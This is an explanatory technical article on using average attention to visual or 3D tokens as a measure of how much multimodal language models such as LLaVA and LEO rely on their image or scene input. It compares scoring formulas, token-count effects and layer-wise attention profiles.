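# Measuring a Multimodal Model's Reliance on Visual or 3D Tokens by Average Attention

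## Perceptual tokens, attention and the question of reliance

Researchers use average attention to perceptual tokens to judge how much a multimodal language model relies on the image or 3D scene in its input. Such a model answers questions in words about non-text input, such as a photograph, a video or a scan of a room. It converts this input into a series of vectors, called perceptual tokens, which sit in one sequence with the words of the question. As the model generates its answer, it computes a numerical weight for every earlier token. The attention score is the sum of the weights on the perceptual tokens, averaged over the answer.

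Multimodal models can often guess an answer from the wording of the question, and the answer alone doesn't show whether the model guessed or used the visual or 3D input. Average attention to the visual or 3D tokens is therefore of interest as a possible sign that the model used them. Whether a high score shows this depends on how attention works and on what "used" means.

### How images and scenes become tokens

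A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. To process an image, it needs vectors of the same length that represent parts of the image. LLaVA, a widely used family of open vision-language models, uses a pretrained image encoder called CLIP to divide the image into square patches and produce a feature vector for each patch. A projection then maps these features into the space of the word vectors. In the first LLaVA, the projection was a single trainable matrix (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). LLaVA-1.5 uses a small neural network instead (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

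LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 × 336 pixels. Its encoder divides each image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, so the language model receives 576 visual tokens per image. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLaVA-Mini* that an eight-second video sampled at one frame per second would take 4,608 tokens.

LLaVA-1.5 places a system prompt first (a fixed text that sets the assistant's general behaviour), then the visual tokens, then the user's question, and the model appends its answer token by token. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts tokens into four corresponding types: system prompt, image, instruction and output. In its sample of image-text pairs, visual tokens made up 64% of the input on average.

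3D language models usually start from a point cloud, a set of coloured points in space. *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (Huang, Yong et al., 2023) introduces LEO, a model that represents a room object by object. A segmentation network proposes the objects. An encoder turns 1,024 points sampled from each object into a vector, and another network adjusts the vectors according to the distances and angles between objects, giving one 3D token per object. LEO can also take a first-person photograph, whose tokens come before the object tokens, so anyone computing an attention score for LEO has to decide whether to count the image tokens.

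Chat-Scene, another object-based model, uses three tokens for each object (*Chat-Scene*, 2023). One is an identifier that lets the model name the object in its answer, one encodes the object's 3D shape, and one encodes its appearance in photographs of the room. A scene with 100 proposed objects therefore takes up 300 tokens. The identifier is a learned entry in the model's vocabulary and does not measure anything in the room, so it is debatable whether it counts as a perceptual token.

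LEO also complicates the division between scene and text. Before the language model starts, LEO multiplies every image and object token, element by element, by a feature vector computed from the instruction. A 3D token in LEO therefore already carries some information about the question.

### What one attention head computes

The language model in all these systems is a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central component is the attention head, which moves information from some positions in the sequence to others.

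A head multiplies the current vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query at position $t$ encodes what kind of information is relevant there, the key at position $s$ encodes what information is available at $s$, and the value is the content that the head will copy. The head takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position $s$ and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Without that division, vectors with many entries would tend to produce large scores, and nearly all the attention weight would go to a single position.

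A softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of position $t$ sum to 1. The head's output at $t$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s} v_s$.

Suppose an answer token can attend to only three positions: a visual token with a score of 2, a word of the question with a score of 1, and itself with a score of 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of this head's attention goes to the image. The visual token's contribution to the output also depends on its value vector, which a different matrix produces.

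The sums run only over positions up to and including $t$ because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the head sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Information can therefore flow only forward through the sequence. In LLaVA-1.5 the visual tokens precede the question, so their vectors are the same whatever the user asks. The system prompt precedes the image, so its vectors contain no information about the image. The question and the answer come after both, so their vectors can contain information from both.

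### Heads, layers and the residual stream

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and attention weights. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 such layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Attention to the image therefore has a separate value for every head, layer and answer token, and the attention score is an average over these values.

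*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers fit together. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Heads and feed-forward networks read from the stream and add their outputs back to it, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added so far. Information persists in the stream unless a later component cancels it. The paper also stresses that a head's queries and keys determine where it reads, separately from its value and output matrices, which determine what it moves.

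The best argument for the attention score is that attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another, since feed-forward networks process each position separately. Any influence the image has on the answer must therefore pass through attention weights somewhere.

After a few layers, the residual stream at a question word may hold information that an attention head copied from the image. The label "text token" identifies where a vector started but is a poor guide to what it contains at layer 20. An answer token can therefore get visual information from the question words while giving little weight to the visual tokens themselves. A score that counts only direct attention from answer to image leaves out this indirect route.

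### The language shortcut

In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) show with a simple example why people want a measure of reliance. Asked "What is the black rectangular object on the wall?" about an indoor scene, a model will almost always answer "TV", whatever the room contains. Black rectangles on living-room walls usually are televisions, so a right answer is poor evidence that the model used the scene. Ma and colleagues found that a blind model, trained only on the questions and answers, could match or beat recent 3D models on a standard benchmark.

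The shortcut is at least as common with images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks with the images and videos withheld. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. Some of that will be chance, since a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice test. They also trained a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, without the X-rays, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck cannot explain.

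These figures depend on the questions as much as on the models. They show that a model could have answered many of the questions without the image, but not whether a model that received the image ignored it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone doesn't show this either, so it labels each answer by comparing it with the answer the same model gives when the image is missing.

### Reliance as a counterfactual

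A model's reliance on perceptual information is how much its answer would change if that information were removed or altered. Given an image or scene $x$ and a question $q$, the model assigns probability $p(y \mid x, q)$ to answer $y$. Reliance concerns how much this probability differs from $p(y \mid x', q)$, where $x'$ is a changed version of $x$, such as a blank, a blurred copy, another scene, or the same scene with one object replaced.

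The choice of $x'$ strongly affects the result. Suppose a room has a television on the wall and a model correctly identifies it. If an experimenter removes the scene, the model guesses and still answers "TV". If the experimenter instead replaces the television with a blackboard, the model answers "blackboard". Removal suggests that the model doesn't rely on the scene, even though replacement shows that it does, because the model's guess happens to match what was in the original room.

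Changing the input can also overstate reliance. *Evidence-RL* (2026) points out that disturbing the whole image may show that a model is sensitive to the image without showing that its answer depends on the detail that supports it. The answer might have shifted because of an irrelevant part of the image, or because of the disturbance itself. Any claim about reliance should therefore specify what was changed and for which questions.

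Attending to the right part of an image is different from relying on it, though the two are easily confused. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) compared attention to the image regions that hold the evidence for an answer with attention to the rest of the image. Deeper layers attended more to the evidence whether or not the model answered correctly. A model can therefore attend to the right place and still give an answer that the evidence contradicts, although it may have used the evidence and misread it.

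Whether an answer is correct also doesn't show whether the model relied on its visual input. A model that miscounts chairs because two of them overlap in the scan gives a wrong answer that depends entirely on the scan. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested for the opposite case, correct answers that don't depend on the image, in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They blurred images in seven steps, until object outlines were indistinguishable, and counted the answers that stayed the same throughout. On RePOPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, about half the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. Guessing afresh at each step would keep a yes-or-no answer constant less than 1% of the time, so luck doesn't explain why so many stayed the same. Some of these answers may still have depended on the image, because blurring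 preserves colour and rough layout.

The presence of information inside a model also doesn't show that the model relies on it. Zhou and colleagues also used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, answered 138 of the unedited images correctly, and for 131 of those it gave the same number after the edit. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that try to recover a fact from a model's internal vectors. Among the edited images for which the model gave the familiar count, a probe at some intermediate layer assigned more than half its probability to the true count in 49.8% of cases. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), the source of these images, reports that probes on the vision encoders reached 95.26% accuracy at counting legs. A probe learns to extract whatever information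 is present, but the model's later layers may not use it.

### The appeal of a single run

Testing reliance directly is laborious. It takes at least a second run of the model and an input altered only in the relevant respect. Removing a television from a point cloud and filling in the wall behind it is harder than editing a photograph of an ostrich. A blind model has to be trained separately.

Attention weights take almost no extra computation by comparison, because the model already computes them to answer. Reading them requires access to the model's internals, which excludes most commercial systems, but it requires no altered input, no retraining and no knowledge of the correct answer. A researcher can compute the average attention score for any question, follow it from layer to layer, and compare it before and after a change in training. Ma and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison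 for two 3D models, which they trained in a way that discounts guessable questions. They found higher average attention to the 3D tokens after training and took this as confirmation that the models now relied more on the scene.

Inferring reliance from attention means using what happened in one run to conclude what would have happened in another. The mechanics of attention guarantee this inference only in the extreme case where no later position gives any weight to the perceptual tokens, in any head or layer, so the answer cannot depend on them. Softmax weights are in principle never exactly zero, so this case arises only when an experimenter deliberately blocks the connections, which is called attention knockout.

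## How the attention score is computed

As a model generates an answer, every attention head in every layer produces a matrix of weights. Each row belongs to a position that attends, and each column to a position that receives attention. The attention score reduces all these matrices to one number. Researchers compute the score in slightly different ways, and the differences can reverse a conclusion about whether a model favours its image or its text.

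### From attention matrices to one number

The calculation uses only the rows that belong to the answer. In each of these rows, the researcher adds up the weights in the columns of the perceptual tokens. If $a_{t,s}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of perceptual positions, this sum is the attention mass:

$$m_t^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{P}} a_{t,s}^{(\ell,h)}$$

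The attention score is the average of these masses over the $N$ answer tokens, $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N L H} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} m_t^{(\ell,h)}$$

Since the weights in each row sum to 1, the score lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0.2 means that, on average, a fifth of the answer tokens' attention went to the perceptual tokens. *LookBack* (2026) defines the same quantity for a single answer token. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) averages over heads but keeps a separate value for each layer, which it calls the visual attention ratio.

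The order of averaging doesn't affect the score for a single question, but it can affect the average across questions. Averaging the per-question scores gives every question equal weight, while pooling all the answer tokens gives a 100-token answer 50 times the weight of a two-token answer.

Suppose a 3D model with one layer and two heads answers a question about a room. The room contains four objects, each represented by one token, and the answer is two tokens long. The attention weights on the objects are as follows:

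| Head | Answer token | Chair | Table | Lamp | Sofa | Object mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 1 | second | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | first | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | second | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The attention score is the average of the four masses, 0.20. Dividing the score by the four object tokens gives a per-token attention of 0.05. If the model had split the same room into eight objects and the masses had stayed the same, the score would still be 0.20, but the per-token attention would be 0.025.

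### The LLaVA-Mini formula

Two studies of 3D models take their calculation from an appendix to *LLaVA-Mini*: the one by Ma and colleagues, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Point, the Vision and the Text*, who introduce a test of spatial reasoning called ScanReQA. In *LLaVA-Mini*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues first average the weights over all heads in a layer, giving $a_{ij}$ for the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. For any two types of token $A$ and $B$, they then compute:

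$$\text{Attn}(A \to B) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in B} a_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{j \in B} a_{ij} > 0\right]}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the denominator counts the tokens of type $A$ that give any weight to type $B$. When $A$ is the answer and $B$ is the image, every answer token is counted, because the image comes earlier in the sequence and softmax weights are positive. The denominator is then the number of answer tokens, and the formula gives the average attention mass in that layer, without dividing by the number of visual tokens.

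In the example above, the two answer tokens have masses of 0.25 and 0.15 after averaging over heads. The numerator is 0.40, the denominator is 2, and the result is again 0.20.

The token count in the denominator matters more for attention from the instruction to the image. Zhang, Fang and colleagues include the system prompt in the instruction, but in LLaVA-1.5 the system prompt comes before the image, so it cannot attend to it. The denominator excludes the system prompt tokens, so the average covers only the instruction tokens after the image.

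Zhang, Peng and colleagues print only the numerator of this formula. But they explain the counting term and describe the result as an average, so they probably left the denominator out of the equation by mistake and used it in the calculation. The printed version would give 0.40 in the example, and larger values for longer answers. Twenty answer tokens with a mass of 0.2 each would give 4, which cannot be a share of attention.

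The same division is missing from the definition of attention allocation in the paper that introduced FastV, a method for discarding visual tokens partway through a model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues define the attention allocation of the image in layer $j$ as

$$\lambda_{img}^{j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{img}^{i,j}$$

where $\alpha_{img}^{i,j}$ is the attention mass that answer token $i$ gives to the image and $n$ is the length of the answer. They average the result over heads and over 1,000 image-text pairs. As printed, the allocations of the four token types add up to $n$. But the paper reports them as percentages, which requires a division by $n$ somewhere.

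*On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies attention allocation to VILA-U, a model that both interprets and generates images. Its formula is also a sum with no division, although the paper describes the result as a fraction of attention. As written, the sum covers every attending position, not just those in the answer, so it includes attention between visual tokens. The paper's percentages may therefore not be comparable with a score computed from answer rows alone.

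### The direction of attention

Ma and colleagues describe their score as the average attention "from 3D point cloud tokens to answer tokens". If "from" refers to the tokens that attend, this score is always zero, because the causal mask prevents the 3D tokens from attending to the later answer tokens. Under this reading, the LLaVA-Mini formula would divide zero by zero.

Ma and colleagues report positive scores and cite *LLaVA-Mini*, where an arrow from $A$ to $B$ means that $A$ attends to $B$. They must therefore have measured the attention weights from answer-token queries to 3D-token keys. Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe the same measurement in the opposite direction, as attention from response tokens to point cloud tokens.

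The two descriptions are easy to confuse because attention and information go in opposite directions. An answer token attends back to a 3D token, and the head then copies the 3D token's value forward to the answer token. "From 3D tokens to answer tokens" describes where the information goes, but someone who used it to choose rows and columns in code would select the wrong part of the matrix.

Some models have a less restrictive mask. PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model from Google, lets the image and the prompt attend to each other, though the image still cannot attend to the answer. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) therefore reports attention from image to text separately from attention from text to image.

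### Total attention and attention per token

An image usually takes up far more tokens than the question about it. It can therefore receive most of the attention in total while each of its tokens receives very little. To measure the second quantity, Chen, Zhao and colleagues define attention efficiency, which divides the allocation by the number of tokens of that type:

$$\epsilon_{img}^{j} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{img}^{i,j}}{|img|}$$

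Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, turn per-token attention into a comparison between text and everything else. Let $A_T$ be the total attention that the text tokens in the input receive from the answer, and $A_O$ the total that the non-text tokens receive. With $|T|$ text tokens and $|O|$ non-text tokens, the Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T / |T|}{A_O / |O|}$$

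An MDI of 1 means that the average text token and the average non-text token receive equal attention. A higher value means that the average text token receives more. The researchers also define an Attention Efficiency Index, which is the text's share of attention divided by its share of the tokens.

Total and per-token measures of attention can differ widely for the same model. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, was tested on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions about images, the image tokens received 54.4% of the input attention in the last two layers. By total attention, the model slightly favoured the image. But the MDI for the same layers was 33.10, so the average text token received 33 times as much attention as the average image token. The two results are compatible because the input contained 3,584 image tokens and only about 119 text tokens. If attention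 had been spread evenly across all tokens, the image would have received 97% of it.

The late-layer results for other kinds of input show the same divergence:

| Model and input | Non-text tokens | Text tokens | Non-text share of input attention | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 3,584 | 118.6 | 54.4% | 33.10 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 2,338.9 | 15.2 | 50.9% | 157.53 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, audio | 80 | 71 | 49.3% | 1.16 |
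| ChatTS-14B, time series | 32.5 | 67.1 | 7.6% | 3.52 |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 24.5 | 596.9 | 14.0% | 0.20 |

The first three models gave about half of their input attention to non-text tokens, yet their MDIs range from 1.16 to 157.53. Most of that range comes from differences in the number of text and non-text tokens. GraphGPT gave only 14% of its attention to the graph, but the graph took up so few tokens that each received, on average, five times as much attention as a text token.

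Which measure is better depends on its purpose. Total attention better reflects how much a head copies from the image, because the head adds up the contributions of all the tokens. Per-token attention is more useful for deciding which tokens to discard, which was the purpose of FastV. But it has a serious drawback for comparing two models' reliance, because it depends on how many tokens each model divides its input into. Chat-Scene uses three tokens per object and LEO uses one, so the same total attention to the same objects would give Chat-Scene a third of LEO's per-token figure.

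The MDI also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wu and colleagues compute per-token attention for each question, average those figures, and then take the ratio, which gives more influence to questions with little text. Their method gives 33.10 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whereas dividing the model's average shares of attention by its average token counts gives a ratio of about 25. At least one of their values looks wrong. They list a late-layer MDI of 28.39 for Kimi-VL-A3B, another vision-language model, but the per-token averages in their appendix give about 2.8.

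Their percentages also differ from the attention score because they rescale the weights so that attention to the input sums to 1, which excludes attention from answer tokens to earlier answer tokens. If 40% of a model's attention went to its earlier output, a 54.4% share of the input attention would correspond to an attention score of about 0.33.

### How the number of tokens affects the MDI

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of token count directly. They kept the text fixed and repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times, which made the input longer without adding information. The late-layer MDI rose in all three models they tested:

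| Model | Original | Five copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
| ChatTS-14B | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| GraphGPT-7B | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

GraphGPT's average attention shifted from being higher on the graph to being higher on the text, although the graph had not changed. Wu and colleagues interpret this as dilution, in which attention is spread over redundant tokens and each one receives less.

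Total attention can move in the opposite direction from the MDI. The Attention Efficiency Index and token counts for GraphGPT imply that the graph's share of input attention rose from 14% to about 19% when the researchers used ten copies. Someone using total attention would therefore conclude that the model had shifted towards the graph, even though the MDI shifted towards the text.

Averaging over heads can produce this pattern by itself. Within a single head, the ratio between two attention weights depends only on the scores of the two tokens, so adding exact copies of a token leaves that ratio unchanged. Suppose the input has one text token and one object token. One head assigns a weight of 0.5 to each, and another assigns 0.99 to the text and 0.01 to the object. The average weights are 0.745 and 0.255, for an MDI of 2.9. With ten identical copies of the object, the text's weight is about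 0.09 in the first head and 0.91 in the second. The average weight is now 0.50 for the text and 0.05 for each copy, so the MDI is 10. The objects' total share has nearly doubled, from 26% to 50%, even though the ratio of the text's weight to each copy's weight is the same as before in both heads.

In real models, however, copies sit at different positions and alter the vectors in later layers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repetition may affect the model in such ways. Their experiment shows that the MDI is sensitive to token count but can't separate a real change in how the model treats its input from the effect of averaging.

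Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, by removing visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The original late-layer MDI was 15.63. After they removed 90% of the tokens at random, it fell to 3.49, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 33.23% to 30.29%. When FasterVLM chose which tokens to keep, the MDI fell to 3.46 and accuracy was 33.70%. The MDI was almost the same in both cases, even though FasterVLM kept more of the information that the model needed. Wu and colleagues call the MDI a diagnostic statistic and not a causal measure. In a separate test, they found that removing the images lowered accuracy most on the questions with the highest MDI.

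### Relative attention

Some visual tokens attract attention whatever the question is. To discount them, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, run the model twice on the same image $x$, once with the real question $q$ and once with a generic instruction $q'$ to describe the image. They then divide one set of attention weights by the other, patch by patch:

$$A_{rel}(x, q) = \frac{A(x, q)}{A(x, q')}$$

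Here $A$ is the attention from the token that starts the answer, averaged over heads. Some models condense the image patches into fewer tokens before passing them to the language model. For these models, the researchers multiply the attention from the answer to each of these tokens by the attention from that token to each patch.

Suppose a patch with a street sign receives a weight of 0.02 when the question is about the sign and 0.005 under the generic instruction. Its relative attention is the ratio of the two, which is 4. A patch of sky that receives 0.10 both times has a relative attention of 1, even though it receives five times as much attention as the sign when the question is about the sign. The measure is unreliable where the generic weight is tiny, because an increase from 0.0001 to 0.0004 also gives a relative attention of 4.

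Relative attention is better suited to finding which part of an image a model attends to than to measuring how much the model relies on the image. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues used it to locate attention when a model answered questions about text in photographs. They added up the relative attention inside the box that contained the answer and divided it by the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image. The ratio was above 1 in most layers and similar for right and wrong answers.

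Zhang, Peng and colleagues use the same name for a different calculation. They divide the attention to one object token by the average attention to all object tokens in that layer. In the worked example, the chair receives an average weight of 0.0875 and the average object receives 0.05, so the chair's relative attention is 1.75. The table and the sofa each have 0.65, and the lamp has 0.95. Because these values always average to 1, they do not measure how much attention the scene received overall and cannot replace the attention score as a test of reliance on 3D input.

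### Getting the weights out of the model

Most current software doesn't keep the attention weights. FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention quickly, processes the sequence in blocks and adds each block's contribution to the output without storing the full matrix of weights. With 3,584 image tokens and 119 text tokens, that matrix would have about 13.7 million entries for every head in every layer.

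The simplest solution is to use a slower implementation that stores the weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for a library of open models, describes a setting that selects the implementation when a model loads. Users can also switch later without reloading the model. The score uses only the rows of weights for the answer, so a researcher can discard the other rows as the model runs.

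It is also possible to obtain the attention mass from a fast implementation, because a head's output is a weighted sum of the values. If a researcher repeats the attention calculation with the same queries and keys, but replaces the value of every perceptual token with 1 and every other value with 0, the output at position $t$ is:

$$\sum_{s \in \mathcal{P}} a_{t,s} \cdot 1 + \sum_{s \notin \mathcal{P}} a_{t,s} \cdot 0 = m_t$$

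This is exactly the attention mass. *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) and *AdaptInfer* (2025) use versions of this method to decide which visual tokens to discard. Both compute a figure for each visual token, which requires several columns of ones and zeros, while the attention score requires only one. The model still generates its answer from the original values.

*Flash-Unified* (2026) ranks tokens by the length of their value vectors, without using attention weights, because tokens that receive more attention tend to have shorter value vectors in the models it examines. This may be good enough for discarding tokens, but it doesn't give the share of attention that the image receives.

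### Choosing the answer rows

A language model predicts each token from the position before it. The first answer token therefore comes from the last position of the prompt, and the attention at that position shapes the prediction. The attention row labelled with the first answer token shows what the model attended to after generating that token.

Shifting every row by one makes little difference for long answers but can change the whole measurement for short ones. If a model answers "TV" as a single token, the row for "TV" helps to predict the next token, probably the end of the answer. A researcher has to read the last row of the prompt to see what the model attended to when it produced "TV". *LookBack* specifies the predicting position for this reason, and Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues also read the position from which the answer begins. The LLaVA-Mini formula refers only to response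 tokens, so whoever implements it has to choose which row to use for each token.

Shanbhag and colleagues measure attention only from the final input position and report the average weight per token separately for image and text. The image average peaks at 0.0013 in PaliGemma. They say the model divides each image into 1,024 tokens, so the image would receive a total attention of 1.33. Since the total cannot exceed 1, they must have used fewer tokens or a different scale for this measurement. Readers can make this check only if a paper reports both the token count and the per-token average.

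Another problem is that attention to the image changes over a long answer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tracked attention through the answers of several models on four benchmarks. Attention to the image was highest in the first few tens of generated tokens, then declined as the models attended more to what they had already written. Part of this decline is expected, because each new answer token adds another position among which attention is divided.

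Longer answers therefore tend to have lower scores. Suppose a model gives the image an attention mass of 0.30 for the first 20 answer tokens and 0.05 after that. A 20-token answer has a score of 0.30 and a 200-token answer has a score of 0.075, even if the first 20 tokens are identical. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, answers averaged 208 tokens for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images and about 14 to 16 for VideoLLaMA3-7B on video, so a difference between their average scores would partly reflect answer length. The same problem affects comparisons before and after training if training changes answer length. Measuring attention over the same number of tokens in each answer avoids the problem, as does measuring it only at the position that predicts the key word.

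*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* also replaces the average over heads and layers with the maximum, to estimate an upper bound on the image's influence. In the worked example, the maximum is 0.40 for the first answer token and 0.20 for the second. Larger models had higher maxima, which the paper interprets as greater reliance on visual evidence. But larger models usually have more heads and layers, and the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher even if the typical head is no different.

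### Sampling error and access

The score also depends on which questions a researcher chooses. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 image-text pairs. Ma and colleagues randomly selected 100 questions from their benchmark, did this three times, and used the standard deviation of the results as error bars. Three results estimate the standard deviation only roughly. If they follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about six times it.

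It is better to calculate one score per question, and estimate uncertainty from the variation between questions, than to treat every answer token as a separate observation. Tokens in the same answer share an image and a question, so counting them separately would overstate the result's precision. Questions about the same room are not fully independent either. To compare a model before and after training, a researcher can subtract the two scores for each question and average the differences. This removes the variation that arises because the model attends more to the scene for some questions than for others.

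Outside researchers can compute the attention score only for open models. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on ScanReQA but could report only the models' accuracy. For the attention analysis they used LEO, an open model built on Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023.

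## How the score varies across layers and heads

For each answer token of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attention score is the average of 1,024 values, one for each of the 32 heads in each of the 32 layers. These values differ widely within a model, and the heads with the highest values are often not the ones that supply the answer.

### Early findings in LLaVA

The best-known early layer profile comes from the 2024 FastV study, in which Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the other 30. In the first two, the average image token received about half as much attention as the average system prompt token. In the other 30, the system prompt received 85% of all attention, and its average token received 472 times as much as the average image token. All 576 image tokens together therefore received only about 1.2 times as much attention as one average system prompt token.

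In *MINT*, Wang, Yang and Zhou (2025) looked at the first layers of the same model separately, using 500 photographs and answers of at most 20 tokens. Most attention went to the image in layer 1, to the question in layer 2, and to the system prompt from layer 3 onward. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that answer tokens in the first two layers attended mostly to earlier answer tokens. Answer length may explain the difference, because a short answer contains few earlier tokens to attend to.

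In *LLaVA-Mini*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues found a similar decline in four LLaVA models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Attention to the image was high in the early layers and then dropped sharply, and in later layers over 80% of attention went to instruction tokens. Early layers spread their attention over nearly all the visual tokens, while later layers attended to only some of them. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports the same kind of decline in LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses many more visual tokens per image. Total attention to the image exceeded total attention to the text only in the early layers.

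Zhang, Fang and colleagues concluded that the question tokens collect visual information in the early layers and that the model later reads it from them. The attention profile is weak evidence for this because their "instructions" include the system prompt, which contains no visual information. The FastV figures imply that the system prompt receives most of the attention to instructions in the later layers, at least in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggested that a few "anchor" tokens gather information from the whole input, but any anchors in the system prompt contain no visual information either.

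### Removing visual tokens from blocks of layers

Zhang, Fang and colleagues also tested the early layers' importance by removing all the visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5 in one block of four layers at a time, from layers 1–4 to layers 29–32. For each block, they measured accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations in photographs, and on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of various visual skills. Removing the tokens from the earliest layers destroyed the model's visual understanding, but removing them from the higher layers had little effect.

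This is better evidence than the attention profile because it measures a change in the answers. But when visual tokens are removed from a layer, the text tokens can't get information from them there, and the visual tokens also miss that layer's processing. The collapse after an early removal may therefore come from the missed processing, even if the text tokens normally get information from the visual tokens later. The small effect of late removals is easier to interpret, although removing the visual tokens from only four layers leaves many others where the model can use the image.

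*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* describes a more severe test on newer models, which removes the visual tokens from a given layer onwards. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 36 layers, were as follows (accuracy in %):

| Benchmark | No removal | Last 5 layers | Last 10 layers | Last 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics) | 72.30 | 73.05 | 70.52 | 52.13 |
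| LogicVista (logic) | 50.89 | 47.54 | 39.96 | 26.12 |
| MMStar (mixed) | 68.00 | 67.47 | 64.47 | 57.20 |
| HallusionBench (illusions) | 73.82 | 73.50 | 71.29 | 68.87 |

Removing the image from the last five layers had little effect, as in LLaVA-1.5. But removing it from the last 15 lowered the model's WeMath score by 20 points and its LogicVista accuracy by nearly half, even though more than half of the layers still had access to the image. The middle layers evidently matter for long reasoning about an image, but how much depends on the task. Accuracy on HallusionBench fell by only five points.

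### Layer profiles in newer models

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* shows that attention to the image in Qwen3-VL also peaks in the middle layers and is weak in the early and late ones, with the same pattern in the 32-billion-parameter version. Part of the difference from LLaVA could come from the measure, because the Qwen3-VL profile uses the head with the most attention to the image in each layer, while the LLaVA-Mini profile averages across heads. A layer in which every head attends moderately to the image would look more important by the average than by the maximum.

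Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, measured per-token attention from the last position of the prompt to the images and text of worked examples in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Each prompt contained four examples, each with an image, a question and an answer, followed by a new image and question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text received more attention than the images in every layer. Gemma-3-12B alternated between layers that favoured text and layers that favoured images.

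These profiles don't cover attention to the image the final question was about. They also measure attention per token, so the images may still have received a large share of the total, as they did when Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro.

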